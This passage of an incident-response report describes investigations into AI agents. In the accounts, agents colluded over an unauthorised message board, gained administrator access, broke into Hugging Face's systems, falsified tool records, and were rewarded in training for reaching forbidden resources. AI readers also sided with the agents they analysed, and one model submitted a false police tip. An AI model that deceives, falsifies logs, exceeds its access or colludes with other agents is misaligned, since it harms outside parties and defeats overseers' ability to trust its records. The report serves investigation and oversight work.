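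The investigators measured the error by hiding one known time, estimating it from its neighbours and comparing the two. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. Nearly 300 estimates were off by more than that, the worst by about nine hours. METR acknowledges that the test makes the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to occur in clusters, where estimating is easy. OpenAI therefore looked up the exact times of 20 actions. For the 10 that had no known time of their own, the estimates were within a few minutes.

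Errors of this size hardly affect a chart of activity by the hour, but they make it hard to tell which of two agents had an idea first when the estimated times are two minutes apart. Evidence that one agent read the other's message before acting is a better guide to the order, and the investigators could often find it by tracing messages to their writers and readers.

### What was missing or false

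Some of the gaps came from the agents' environment. Resetting an agent's workspace could remove recent entries from its transcript, and an unknown share of transcripts stopped early. Agents also communicated in places the copy of the board didn't cover, including outside services, though METR believes these carried only a small part of the traffic.

Other gaps came from the terms of the investigation. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data dated from 7 July or later. The agents' use of message boards in May and their later activity against OpenAI's infrastructure were out of scope. The investigators also couldn't query the main model to test their explanations, because OpenAI had deactivated it and locked it away after the incident, which was a sensible containment measure.

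OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the systems that ran it, so they could have changed or deleted messages. METR thinks significant changes are unlikely but can't rule them out. A copy from 13 July would have left less doubt.

METR estimates that over 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified tool records, but OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The investigators found only small and obvious cases, but well-made ones would be harder to notice. The receiving system's own log, such as Hugging Face's record of what reached its servers, might expose them, but a hash chain wouldn't.

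### AI readers and their mistakes

Three people could not read all this in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in model use. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much to check closely.

The investigators caught several mistakes. One agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another described differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. A search for falsified tool records missed at least one case the investigators already knew about.

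A bias in favour of the agents under investigation may be more serious, because it is harder to spot. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-sounding description, and the AI reader's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader then suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound worse than it was, partly because other agents had approved the change. According to METR, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

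GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the incident. The investigators found no lies in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed any. A model from another developer would have reduced this risk, though it could have shared the other weaknesses. Spot checks don't replace measuring a model's precision and recall against human labels, so counts based on these readings are rough.

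Hugging Face had a similar amount of material and used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. According to Fortune (2026), most of the 17,600 actions failed, so the number of attempts is a poor measure of the damage. Elastic, a security company, notes that Hugging Face first tried hosted models from leading developers, but the models' safety filters blocked the attack material, so it had to use its own analysis agents. METR's investigators ran into similar filters until OpenAI switched them off. A company that plans to use a model for this work should test it on old attack logs before an incident happens.

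### From what happened to why

The transcripts from July showed what the agents did and what reasons they wrote down, but not how the model had come to behave this way. To investigate that, OpenAI went back to the training runs and had models review the reasoning, actions and outputs of millions of earlier attempts at tasks.

OpenAI found that agents probed infrastructure outside the task more often during a training run that contributed to the main model. Serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents also increased, though the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant. In some cases the training had rewarded such behaviour. One agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original found a way to reach it, copied it and received a reward for a correct answer.

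This is good evidence that training contributed, because it includes both the behaviour and the reward that followed. The size of the increase is less certain. OpenAI improved its searches with hindsight and doesn't give their error rates. The curve would also rise if the model wrote more openly about its shortcuts.

The tasks were probably a contextual cause. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Difficulty may have led agents to look for a way around the task, or it may have kept them running long enough to discover the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets did use the board more.

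OpenAI also ran an experiment to measure how often a model compromised outside infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. It tested the model first with the simple standing instructions it uses in research, then with the harness and instructions of its commercial coding agent. In preliminary results, the rate with the commercial set-up could fall to less than 1% of the rate with the research instructions. This is stronger evidence than a reading of the transcripts, because the researchers changed the suspected cause. But they changed the harness and the instructions together, so the result doesn't show which one mattered. OpenAI doesn't name the model it tested, and it may not be the main one from the incident, because access to that model was restricted.

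OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's timeline, data from Hugging Face's servers was first disclosed early on 11 July, so the alert would have come by early on 10 July. This is a retrospective estimate, and OpenAI built the current system after studying the incident. OpenAI doesn't give the system's false alarm rate, which affects how seriously on-call staff would have taken the alert.

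An alert on 27 June reached the right people, but they let the run continue. OpenAI now expects the teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This new rule may matter as much as the new monitor.

### Logs that nobody had searched

In another case, on 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, falsely indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The company informed the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Anthropic disclosed the tip in a report on 9 October, along with a second case in which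 a model had submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission.

Anthropic had looked through its logs several times in between, but for other things. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in July the company reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation transcripts after some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August it ran automated monitors over recent evaluations of unreleased models, looking for agents that had escaped their test environment or used a mistake in its set-up, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The false tip fits neither description, because Haiku 4.5 was already public and its task sent it to real websites.

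In a tool log, the submission would probably have looked like a success, because the agent filled in a form and the website accepted it. A search for errors or escapes would have missed it. A better search would have listed every form that an agent submitted to an outside website, regardless of what the model wrote about it. If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after 30 days, the evidence would have been gone by mid-August.

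The volume of logs makes such searches difficult. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later two-stage search. If the first stage of a search that size wrongly flagged only one transcript in 10,000, the second stage would still have to rule out about 48,000 harmless ones.

The same article describes how one of the models, Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, although its environment contained clear evidence that it wasn't. This looks like what Ezell and colleagues call an error of understanding. The log can show that the model received the evidence and wrote the opposite, but it is less certain whether the stated belief caused the model's actions.

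### Investigating without the operator's logs

Transluce looks for agents' activity in public traces, such as the records of urlquery, a service that scans web addresses and publishes the results. It doesn't need permission from the company that ran the agent, so it can find incidents that the company hasn't noticed or disclosed.

Logs do not always show which AI system acted or who ran it. Two entries in Transluce's own index of investigations list the model and operator as unknown. One describes searches of historical newspapers in five archives. The other describes two attempts to analyse a piano recording for a question in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test for AI models. One of those attempts spread its code across 42 web addresses.

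A public trace can show that someone requested a certain address at a certain time, and sometimes what the address contained. It usually can't show what instructions the agent had or whether it had permission. It may not even show that an agent made the request, since a person can run a similar script. Transluce can therefore describe actions and suggest a likely task, but it can say little about system factors or cognitive errors. Its sample is also uneven because it omits agents that never used a public scanning service.

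Anthropic had the opposite problem with the false tip. It had the transcript, but for weeks nobody knew there was anything to look for. Outside traces are therefore useful even to a company with complete logs. A website's complaint or a public scan can supply a time and an address, which the company can use to search its records for the matching run.

### An order of work for responders

These cases suggest an order for the responder's work. For the shop's second refund, it would look like this:

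1. Contain. Remove the agent's permission to pay refunds, without deleting its workspace or correcting its notes yet.
2. Preserve. Copy the logs of runs 41 and 58, all versions of note m-31, the encrypted reasoning and the harness's settings, and suspend automatic deletion.
3. Establish the effects. Search the payment service's list for orders with more than one refund, match each payment to a tool call, and contact the customers.
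4. Seek the causes. Read the retrieval record, the reasoning and the self-critique, form a hypothesis, and test it with reruns.

The responder should contain the incident first, because a correct diagnosis doesn't stop the harm, as the events of 27 June showed. The responder should use the measure that destroys as little evidence as possible. Revoking a credential or cutting a network connection stops most harm and leaves the files in place, whereas rebuilding a server may erase them. If the agent has left something harmful in public, the responder has to save a copy before removing it, as OpenAI did with the files in the outside storage account.

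The first records to preserve are those the agent could change and those that will soon expire. Other organisations hold some of them, so the shop should quickly ask its model provider and the payment service to keep theirs. Ezell and colleagues recommend two items that a responder could easily forget: the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it, and how the agent gained access to it. In the Hugging Face incident, tracing how the agent gained access led to credentials that needed replacing.

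Responders should establish an incident's effects before its causes because other people are waiting to learn the effects. Hugging Face, for example, needed to know which credentials the agents had, not why they sought them. Responders can usually answer such questions by checking tool records against outside records. Before reporting that the harm is limited to certain accounts, they should test the coverage of the logs, as METR did with its random messages.

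Causes take the longest to establish and remain the least certain. The two reports on the Hugging Face incident appeared on 26 August, more than five weeks after OpenAI had identified its agents' role. The steps also overlap, because an agent's reasoning may mention an account that the responder hasn't checked, and the responder then has to go back and look for effects there.

The shop can repay its customers without knowing why the agent paid twice, but it should find out why before it restores the agent's permissions. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI closed the route that the agents had used through Artifactory, and it resumed the tests on 7 July. Within about a day, the same kinds of agent, with the same kinds of task, were back on the internet by another route. Before the shop switches refunds back on, it should block second refunds on the same order and repeat the crash from run 41 in a test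 copy to confirm that the block works.
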